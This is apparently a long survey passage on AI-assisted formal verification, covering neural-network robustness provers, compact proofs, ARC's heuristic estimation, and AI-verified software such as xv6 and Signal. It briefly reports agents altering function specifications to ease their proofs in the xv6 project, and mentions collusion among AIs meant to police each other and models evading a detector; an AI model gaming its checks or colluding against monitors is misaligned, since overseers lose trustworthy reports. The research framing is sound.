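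The same project contains a new definition that might matter to safety researchers. Real AI systems rarely see each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent and measure how much that belief reveals on a scale from 0 to 1. If the players are AIs that are supposed to police each other, cooperation between them means collusion. In one setting with eight programs, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 0.47, but a fully cooperative one appeared at 0.48. A computer found the thresholds by listing the equilibria, but people had to define the measure of how much one program knows about another. The researchers acknowledge a wide gap between these toy programs and large neural networks.

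Levine wrote his survey with AI collaborators, and the work on the problems in the survey led to the correction of Critch's theorem. Finding a mistake in a ten-year-old line of work is a gain that the dialogue left out.

Theorists who work mainly on new concepts report much less help from language models. In a 2026 forum discussion, John Wentworth, who works on natural latents with David Lorell, said that Lorell tried to hand something to a model about once a day. Wentworth said the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts to complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, he said, they were almost always useless and strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. Anthropic's Claude Code, however, had dramatically sped up the pair's programming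 even before Claude Fable came out. When someone asked whether Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol did better at theory, the reply was that it was not yet clear, but that both were better at what earlier models could already do fairly well.

This is the experience of two people, and newer models have come out since. But a more systematic test found some of the same strengths and weaknesses. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten solved but unpublished research problems, and had experts grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten. The systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved one problem by adapting the proof of an earlier theorem by the same mathematician. Referees often complained that the AI explained routine steps in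 detail and passed too quickly over the hardest ones. But one solution, in probability theory, impressed them with a new approach, so such systems can do more than recombine familiar arguments.

So far, the gains are largest where exact definitions already existed, as in Kosoy's work on prediction and the theory of programs that read each other. There have been no comparable gains on corrigibility or the missing "if". This fits the sceptics' account of those two problems, but it makes estimates of a week or a month look too low for the parts of the field that are already mathematical. Provers this strong have existed only for months, and it may take longer than that to tell whether a new definition is useful.

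### Whether AI can supply the definitions

If definitions are the slow step and AI can write good ones, the dispute matters much less. AI has become good at writing down definitions that people already have, which is a different task from inventing them. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, April 2026) describes a formal theory as a tower, with basic terms and axioms at the bottom, then further definitions, then supporting lemmas and notation, and finally the theorems. In a test on Euclidean geometry, the best method translated 71.4 percent of the theorem statements, but only because people had already formalised everything below them. According to Min and colleagues, no method attempted the lower layers.

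That changed within months. The thousands of agents that formalised the 26 textbooks had to write definitions as well as theorems, and *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalises whole research papers. Experts judged 473 of its 494 items faithful to the source. The other 21 had also compiled in Lean without gaps, so the kernel did not detect their errors.

Judging such translations is hard because there is no neutral test of whether two statements mean the same thing. Min and colleagues give the example of a claim that a certain integral is greater than zero. The integral equals 1/4, so one could translate the claim as "1/4 > 0", but most mathematicians would call that a bad translation. If two statements counted as equivalent whenever each could be proved from the other, 1 + 1 = 2 would be equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem.

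Inventing definitions is harder to study than proving theorems. Abouzaid and colleagues consider good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proofs, but they tested only proofs because they had no concrete proposal for measuring the other two. People direct and review the plans for Tau Ceti, a Lean library written entirely by AI, though this may be as much out of caution as because of any limit on the AI.

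Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, write that to discover mathematics on its own, a machine would need to propose new definitions, pick out a few of its proposals as interesting, and give reasons for the choice. It has to be selective because there are so many possible proposals. If it starts with ten statements, joins every pair with "and", and then does the same with the results, after three rounds it has about 100 million statements, none worth reading.

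Definitions in alignment theory also have to fit real agents, because the field studies something in the real world. The essay *Agent foundations* describes it as an attempt to understand agents by almost entirely mathematical methods.

A prover could help only partly with an open problem from Barasz and colleagues' 2014 paper on FairBot, which was to find a natural definition of the best program of this kind. Suppose a program X is best if no other program does better than X against any opponent. No program qualifies, because for every X one can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. A prover could eliminate dozens of candidate definitions this way in an afternoon. But PrudentBot looks like a good program partly because people don't expect to meet an opponent that punishes it for no reason. The researchers asked whether this expectation could be formalized elegantly, which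 requires deciding which opponents matter rather than working out what follows from a definition.

### Results that would change minds

Theorists could test Kosoy's loop on problems like this one. They would record whether each revision of a definition came from a machine's proof or counterexample, or from their own thinking. If machine results prompted most revisions, and the time between revisions fell from months to days, Yudkowsky's estimate would be badly wrong. It would also count against his estimate if specialists accepted a definition of corrigibility that its inventors had reached by discarding many drafts that machines had refuted.

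Kosoy should lower her estimate of what provers can do if AI solves the field's precisely stated problems and the answers don't change the theory. There are few enough of these problems to check, including her question about zipline complexity, Levine's about proof lengths, and the one about proofs of consistency. After each solution, one could ask the theorists which definitions they would now revise or which new conjectures they could state. If they could name none after ten solutions, a lack of proofs was not what held them back.

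The history of logical induction suggests a way to test whether a machine can produce definitions. The test can use a known result because, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out, a discovery only has to go beyond what the machine already knew. Developers could train a model on text from before 2016, give it a list of properties that a reasoner should have when it is unsure about mathematics, and ask for one criterion that implies them all. Experts would grade its answers alongside human attempts without knowing which were which. Success would mean that a general model can do the work that Yudkowsky thought no prover could, but failure would be hard to interpret, since a model trained on less text might simply be weaker.

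The experiment could also include a proof-only system, which would be given the same properties, written as formal statements with no prose. It might find a criterion that implies every property on the list but that no theorist can understand. If it instead found one as simple as the market, then even Kosoy would have underestimated what a prover could do.

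## What can be proved about trained neural networks

Research on trained networks can proceed without new definitions of trust or corrigibility. Because a trained network is a fixed formula, researchers have written programs that automatically prove exact claims about its outputs. An annual competition has compared these programs since 2020. Most of the claims cover only one network on a small range of inputs.

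### A proof about two neurons

The standard claim is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer. Suppose f sorts images into classes, x₀ is one image, and ε is a small number. Then f is robust at x₀ if

```
for every image x:
  if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,
  then f(x) and f(x₀) are the same class
```

This definition of robustness doesn't depend on what the image shows. If a network classifies an image of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and makes the same mistake for every nearby image, it is perfectly robust at that image.

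A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how a proof works:

```
y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)
```

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network answers "yes" when y is positive. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the answer is yes. To prove that it stays yes when each input is off by at most 0.1, one can work out the range of every quantity in turn:

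```
a is in [0.9, 1.1]         b is in [0.4, 0.6]
a + b is in [1.3, 1.7]     a − b is in [0.3, 0.7]
ReLU changes neither, because both ranges are positive
y is in [1.3 − 0.7, 1.7 − 0.3] = [0.6, 1.4]
```

The lowest possible value is above zero, so the network is robust at this point. A few additions have covered infinitely many inputs.

The true range is narrower. Both sums are positive, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The interval method's range is twice as wide because it treats the two neurons as unrelated. For y to be as low as 0.6, a would have to be 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second.

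### Why bounds loosen, and what it costs to tighten them

In a deeper network, the next layer would start from the overly wide range and add its own error. If each of ten layers doubled the width, the final range would be about a thousand times too wide. It would almost certainly include both positive and negative values, even if the network's answer never changed.

Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose we want to prove that y ≥ 0.7 for the two-neuron network. This is true, but the lower bound of 0.6 is too weak to prove it. Branch-and-bound cuts the range of a in half and bounds y on each half. When a is between 0.9 and 1.0, a + b is at least 1.3 and a − b is at most 0.6, so y is at least 0.7. The other half gives the same bound, which completes the proof. In general, pieces of width w give a lower bound of 0.8 − w, so proving y ≥ 0.75 takes four pieces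 and proving y ≥ 0.79 takes twenty.

Splitting the input range takes little computation when there is only one input. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The best programs avoid much of this splitting by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. They express each neuron in terms of the inputs, so in the example the two a's cancel and the exact answer, 2b, appears at once. The difficulty comes from neurons that could be either positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) has a bend at zero and no single straight line describes it. The program can still place it between two lines:

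```
αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2     for any α from 0 to 1
```

It then adjusts α to make the final bound as tight as possible. If that isn't enough, it considers z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately, since ReLU is a straight line in each case. Splitting k neurons this way can produce 2ᵏ cases, or about a billion for 30 neurons, although good bounds often settle most of them early.

### How large the networks are

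α,β-CROWN, which uses this combination, won the 2026 competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The time limits averaged less than two and a half minutes per problem.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes bounds but never splits, settled 1,551 problems. Only 544 of those were proofs, so splitting and better bounds matter far more for proving a property than for finding a violation.

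The networks varied enormously in size:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a neural controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image classification with vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classification with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image classification with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because it covers only 18 problems about one network, VGGNet16, in a 2022 benchmark. The benchmark for transformers, the kind of network behind language models, uses much smaller networks. The largest open-weight language models have over a thousand times as many parameters as VGGNet16.

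The number of parameters is also a poor measure of what a proof covers. In one of the benchmarks, each colour value in an image may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A proof for one photograph does not cover a second photograph outside that range. Researchers had also trained the networks in that benchmark with a method meant to make them easier to verify.

The verifiers also make mistakes. The competition takes away 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, still had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. When a verifier reports that a property holds, people have to trust its code, because the competition doesn't yet require a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

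Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers model the network's arithmetic with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. Near the boundary between two answers, the actual program may therefore do something the proof rules out.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to write proofs that cover every possible input, rather than only inputs near one example, by first working out how a network does its task. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest.

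The network has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, which is 99.92 percent on average. The method is impractical for larger networks because each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64.

Gross and colleagues then reverse-engineered the networks. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these networks, the order of the numbers in the input hardly matters. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network copies whichever number gets the most. A 50 therefore gets nearly 500 times as much attention as a 45.

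With this knowledge, a proof can check only sequences that contain at most three different numbers, and assume the worst about how the others behave. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than running the model on every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95 percent. A proof sixteen times shorter still guarantees 70 percent.

The team built 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding led to tighter bounds. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside networks, can therefore test an explanation by using it in a proof. An explanation that sounds convincing but leaves out something important will produce a weak bound.

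Short proofs give worse bounds because nobody can explain some parts of the network. These parts have small effects that look like noise, but a proof has to allow for the most harmful combination. Suppose there are 100 such effects, each at most 0.01 in size. If they are independent and equally likely to go either way, their total is typically no more than about 0.1. A proof that can't establish their independence has to allow for a total of 1.

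There was also a practical obstacle, since people had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a possible way around it. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes activity in many layers of another network using one shared list of features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. If the description is off by at most e after one layer, the error after the next is at most

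```
K × e + δ
```

where K measures how much the layer can magnify a difference, and δ is the new error the description makes there. With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, an error that starts at zero can exceed 10 after ten layers.

As expected from that arithmetic, the method doesn't yet work for whole networks. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, it gave meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the full model. Changing how the crosscoder was trained helped somewhat. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron, the modified crosscoder retained about 60 percent of a layer's performance, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary one.

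Other recent projects handle larger models by proving less about them. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates to separate blocks of a transformer and combines them using a theorem proved in Lean. For the language model TinyLlama, however, the theorem assumes error bounds that the researchers measured on data. Lean's kernel can check the reasoning from those measurements, but not whether the errors stay as small on new inputs.

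*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses automatic solvers to check claims about how a network decides which quotation mark or bracket to close. To do this with a network the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, Somani removed its normalisation layers and replaced some attention components with short programs. The guarantee covers the altered network on a stated set of inputs.

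*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead searches for a small circuit that provably agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this method and compact proofs still work only on small models.

### Certificates for neural controllers

Controllers have fewer inputs than image classifiers, but they act repeatedly, so a proof has to cover what happens over time. In the power-grid example, it was enough to show that a frequency within the limits stayed within them at the next step. This approach fails for many machines. For a car driving towards a wall, with d the distance in metres and v the speed in metres per second, the specification is d ≥ 0. A car one metre from the wall at motorway speed satisfies it, but no controller can keep the car from crashing.

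The proof therefore needs a stricter condition that leaves room to brake. If the car can slow down by b metres per second every second, it stops within v²/2b metres. This suggests the condition

```
B(d, v) = v² − 2bd ≤ 0
```

With b = 5, a car moving at 20 metres per second must be at least 40 metres away. Engineers call B a barrier function. It is a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies that a property holds.

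Let u be the braking that the network commands. The speed falls at rate u and the distance falls at rate v, so B changes at the rate

```
−2vu + 2bv = 2v(b − u)
```

If u is at least b whenever B reaches zero, B can't become positive, and the car never hits the wall. To prove that the car never hits the wall, it is therefore enough to check the network's output on the curve where B is zero. A verifier can cover that curve with small boxes and bound the output on each, as in the two-neuron example.

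Another kind of certificate, a Lyapunov function, proves that a system settles into a desired state. The function's value must fall over time until the system reaches that state, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

An engineer can write the certificate by hand for a car on a straight road, but for more complicated machines researchers often train a second network to act as the certificate, then verify it together with the controller. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using the competition's winner for such problems. The networks are tiny, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs in the competition's benchmark of neural certificates. Dividing each of six inputs into 100 parts would produce a trillion boxes, so the number of inputs limits these methods more than the size of the controller does.

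As in the power-grid example, the guarantee depends on the numbers in the model, such as b, which would be much lower on ice. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking certificates while a system is running instead of only beforehand.

### Why ARC wants estimates instead

ARC, the group behind the conjecture about coincidences in circuits, supported the work on compact proofs but concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal" (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*). A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction, including ones that nobody has reason to expect.

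Researchers found a curve-detecting neuron in an image network and an earlier neuron that passes it the information. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Most people would assume this until someone pointed to a neuron that did.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to make heuristic arguments precise. A heuristic argument is a checkable explanation that supports an estimate without proving it. By default, the estimate assumes that quantities are unrelated, and it is revised when someone points out a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate when no pattern is known. For networks trained to find the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

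ARC measures how good an explanation is in bits of surprise, where fewer is better. In its example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has eight inputs and always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is a separate coincidence that counts as one bit, for a total of 256. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this adds one bit but reduces the total to about 107. A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half, so one of the two must be true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits in all, and no surprise remains. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general.

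The intended use is to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Testing can't do this well, because a one-in-a-billion event probably won't appear in a million tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical disaster that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of the disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. A program given this structure can estimate that probability from about three million samples, whereas direct testing would need about 10¹⁸.

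The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a hidden trigger made them all occur together, the disaster could be a trillion times more likely than estimated. ARC answers that such a trigger would be part of the network's structure, so an adequate explanation has to include it.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC turned this hope into a more exact claim. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. According to the matching sampling principle, a method that reasons from the network's structure can always do at least as well:

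```
For every type of network there is an estimator G such that,
for every setting of the parameters, there is an explanation,
not much longer than the parameters, with which:
1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network
2. G's average squared error is at most ε² × the variance
3. G is mechanistic
```

The second condition averages over randomly chosen questions about the network because, if there were only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

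The third condition excludes ordinary sampling, which would otherwise satisfy the principle immediately. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that an estimate may never rely on unexamined inputs resembling examined ones. Suppose a network takes n bits, the average output is 0 according to a rough argument, and the estimator finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ unless the explanation includes a reason for the other outputs to be 1 as well. ARC wants this restriction because it worries about models that behave well on every input anyone tests but not on others, where generalizing from the tested inputs would give the wrong answer.

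Nobody can give the whole principle to a prover because one of its conditions has no definition, but it is possible to prove theorems about particular cases. In May 2026, ARC's researchers published theorems about one such case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers simple layered networks with random weights and random inputs. Its method tracks the statistics of each layer forward through the network, without running the network on any input.

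For one neuron, the first step is to calculate the average of ReLU(z) exactly. If z follows a standard bell curve, this average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In later layers the values no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method also tracks cumulants, which include the mean, the variance and measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

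For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, provided the accuracy is high enough. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much. It did even better with rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the computation needed for N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N to within 30 percent.

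The method is weaker on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, n is the number of neurons per layer, and K is the highest order of cumulant they track. With K = 2, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply (L/n)ᴷ by 64. ARC then sponsored a contest on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase were mostly variations of sampling. To give ARC's approach a better chance in the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which makes L/n the same as in ARC's successful experiment.

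Trained networks are harder, and the theorems don't cover them. Training can make particular high-order patterns important, and the method ignores most of these. ARC hopes to record each new structure as it forms during training, because the structure might be impossible to recover from the finished network. A researcher at ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". On current evidence, heuristic arguments are no closer than proofs to making a large trained model safe. There is still good reason to keep working on them, because they don't have to assume the worst at every step.

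### Where a better prover would help

A stronger prover would be most useful where a proof depends on finding one well-chosen object, such as a barrier function, an invariant or a tighter bound on a group of neurons. In compact proofs, it could look for a procedure that computes a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights, and prove once that the procedure is valid for every network of that type. This would automate a step that people did by hand for each task and that limited progress. The prover could also work on the open mathematics behind ARC's estimates, such as the conjecture about depth.

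General models have begun to do this work. Two developers used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months. It combines several published techniques with a fast solver that may be new, and it settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) describes automated research on what a one-layer transformer can compute, in which Lean checks the proofs and a human expert checks the statements. The theorems concern what a design could do after suitable training, so they don't establish what any particular trained network does.

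Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, so unless NP equals coNP, some true properties of these networks have no short proof. This limit applies to every prover. The two-neuron network is robust for a simple reason, but a large network might never misbehave even though there is no proof of this of feasible length.

A more basic problem is that the properties people care about most in language models are hard to state formally. Robustness is easy to state because it compares one output of the network with another. Honesty depends on whether an output matches what the network believes, and harmlessness depends on how the output affects people. A network's inputs and outputs don't include its beliefs or these effects, and there is no agreed formula for finding beliefs in its weights. If a model never outputs a string from a fixed list of passwords, a prover could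 show this. But before it could show that the model never misleads anyone, someone would have to define "mislead" formally, which is the problem of specification.

One way round this is to train a second network to detect harmful answers, and prove that the first never produces an answer that the second flags. This claim can be stated formally, and ARC's plan contains something similar. But the theorem would not rule out harmful answers that the detector misses, and a model more capable than the detector might produce them.

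The claim would probably also be false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of 1,000 fragments, nearly all of them gibberish, and a large model is likely to produce something objectionable in response to at least one. A more realistic goal is to show that harmful answers are very rare among the questions people really ask, which requires a mathematical description of those questions. The researcher at ARC points out that nobody can work out from a network's weights how often people want help with homework or advice about relationships. Someone has to measure this, and the guarantee lapses if people start asking for different things.

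## Verified code for safety-critical software

Ordinary software is easier to prove things about than a trained network because a programmer usually knows why each line is there. The basic method for such proofs dates from the 1960s, and engineers have since used it on compilers, operating systems and a military helicopter. Until recently it took so much expert labour that few other projects could use it.

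### Three checks on a loop

The program below divides a by b using only subtraction. All the numbers are whole numbers.

```
requires   a ≥ 0  and  b > 0

q = 0
r = a
while r ≥ b:
    r = r − b
    q = q + 1

ensures    a = q × b + r  and  0 ≤ r < b
```

The specification consists of the precondition on the first line, which whoever runs the program must guarantee, and the postcondition on the last line, which must then be true when the program finishes. With a = 17 and b = 5, the loop runs three times and ends with q = 3 and remainder r = 2.

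The loop can run any number of times, so the proof relies on an invariant, in this case a statement that is true whenever the program reaches the top of the loop:

```
a = q × b + r  and  r ≥ 0
```

Three checks complete the proof:

1. The invariant is true at the start. With q = 0 and r = a, the first part becomes a = a, and the precondition gives r ≥ 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. A pass takes b away from r and adds 1 to q, so q × b + r stays the same. The pass only happens if r ≥ b, so the new r isn't negative.
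3. It gives the right answer at the end. The loop stops only when r < b, and this together with the invariant is the postcondition.

The checks are easy algebra once somebody has found the invariant. The statement r ≥ 0 alone passes the first two checks but is too weak for the third. The statement q = 0 is true at the start but false after one pass through the loop. A large program needs thousands of invariants that fit together.

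These checks prove only that the answer is right if the loop ends. They never use the condition b > 0, so all three still succeed when b = 0, even though the loop then runs forever. Proving that the loop ends also requires showing that r falls by at least 1 on every pass and can't go below zero.

In Dafny, a programming language built for this kind of proof, the programmer writes the specification and invariants next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to do the checks. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that people often still have to supply the invariants and other hints, which requires a kind of logic most developers have never studied.

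### What verification cost before AI

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system that has to run with full control of the machine. It has about 10,000 lines of C, and its proof has about 480,000 lines of Isabelle. According to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. Proving it correct took eleven more, and the team spent another nine on research into the tools.

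CompCert, a verified C compiler, took much less work. The compiler and its proof total 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. One sentence is enough to specify a compiler, since the translated program has to do what the original does, but nobody can describe a correct microkernel so briefly. A compiler also works in stages that can be proved separately, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on each other.

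In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his random testing tool had found in C compilers. CompCert had a few, in an unverified part of the compiler and in the description of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle section, though every other compiler tested had bugs there.

The American defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against attackers in a programme called HACMS. It first gave professional hackers six weeks and the full source code of several vehicles. Among other things, they took control of a small drone in flight. Researchers then rebuilt the drone's software and proved that it never misuses memory and that it drops any message without valid credentials. The hackers were given another six weeks and could not break in.

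In the next, harder test, the researchers put an unverified Linux system with camera software on the same computer as the code that controlled the drone's mission, used seL4 to separate the two, and gave the hackers full control of the Linux side. During a flight, the hackers destroyed the camera software but couldn't affect the flying. They also failed to break out of the Linux side on Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

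The first of these results doesn't show how much the proofs contributed, because the researchers had also replaced the drone's operating system and rewritten much of its code in a safer language. The second tests a theorem more directly, because the developers had proved that seL4 keeps the two sides apart, and the attackers started from inside one of them.

Fisher and colleagues concluded that engineers should verify only the parts that everything else depends on, which also fits the verified firewall ARIA's programme has considered. They also recommended writing code and proof together, because proving things about existing code is harder, but AI has made this advice look out of date.

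### Small tasks in 2025

Vericoding means giving an AI a formal specification and asking for a program with a proof that it meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested nine language models on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best in all three languages:

| Language | GPT-5 | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 76% | 87% |
| Verus | 31% | 47% |
| Lean (a separate set of 4,006 tasks) | 38% | 42% |

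In a variant of the test, the models also received a description of each task in ordinary English. GPT-5's success rate fell to 69 percent in Dafny and 22 percent in Verus, and most of the other models did no better with the description than without it. On small tasks, the formal specification apparently contained everything the models needed. This is encouraging for a proof-only system, which couldn't read the description, but all nine models tested were general models that had learned from human code.

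Models were already better at the narrower task of supplying missing hints. DafnyBench removes invariants and similar annotations from finished programs and asks a model to restore enough of them for the proof to succeed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 68 percent in the original study to about 89 percent for one model in the 2025 retest, and 96 percent for all the models combined. The programs are short and people had already written both the code and the specification, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that models could verify a whole operating system.

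### Whole libraries in 2026

Interest in verification grew as AI began to write more code than people could review. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that checking code has to speed up as much as writing it has.

The largest projects of 2026 all concerned compiled programs, meaning the instructions that a processor runs:

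| Software | What the theorem covers | Where the specification came from | Size of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries | No crashes at 239 entry points | Existing tests | 180 million lines of Rocq | A few weeks |
| Part of the messenger Signal | Selected security guarantees | Human experts | Over 3 million lines of Lean | Four weeks |
| xv6, a small operating system | What appears on the screen after certain commands | Two researchers | 1.6 million lines of Rocq | 102 days |

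Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the first project, a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test provides most of a specification, because it defines how to call the library and what counts as a failure. The researchers only had to replace "the inputs we tried" with "every input". Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover all inputs under 64 megabytes, for a single-threaded program on a modelled processor and a modelled Linux.

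OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One of the bugs was a security hole in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Never crashing is a modest requirement, because a library can meet it and still return wrong answers. In a more demanding case, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

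Google DeepMind's project tried to prove stronger properties about less code. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) present AlphaProof Code, a group of agents that proved Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. People decided what to prove and had to review about 1 percent of the code (Schock, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). As a test, the team put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and both times the agents proved that the copy was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification rules out real mistakes. The proof covers a small test program for messages between two people, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

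A program can sometimes generate the specification without human judgment, as when the specification is that a translation must mean the same as the original. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean, with a proof that each translation matches the original. AI models completed 97 percent of the translations on their own. People solved the six hardest in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed almost three person-years for the whole job. The method suits any move from an old programming language to a new one, though it also carries over the old program's mistakes.

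### An operating system from the processor up

xv6 is a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and nobody designed it with verification in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it with Claude Code.

Under the main theorem, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers several other commands, as well as files that survive a restart. It holds even with eight processor cores working at once, events happening in any order, and the power failing at any moment. If the kernel could overwrite the wrong part of memory, or let one program corrupt another's files, some sequence of events would put the wrong text on the screen and the theorem would be false.

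Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the specifications of the kernel's parts. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The agents wrote the proofs, which the researchers didn't need to read.

The researchers did need to watch the specifications. Early on, the agents sometimes changed what a function was supposed to do because that made the proof easier. The researchers then put each specification in its own file, separate from the proof, so that the agents knew what to leave alone. Near the end, they asked an agent to confirm that the work was finished. It answered that the theorem about surviving a power cut was empty, because the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. That assumption was already in a long design document, but neither researcher had read all of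 it.

The work exposed thirteen bugs, including ten in the kernel and one in `grep`, a search program that stopped searching when it reached a very long line. In one kernel bug, a processor core could keep old instructions in its cache after xv6 had loaded a new program into the same memory, and then run the old ones. Another could lose a file's disk space if two programs created and deleted files at the wrong moment. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a fix for this bug but worried that it might break something else, so they added it to the official version of xv6 only after proving the whole kernel correct with the fix in place.

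The other two bugs were outside xv6, one in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor and one in the tool that converts that description into Lean.

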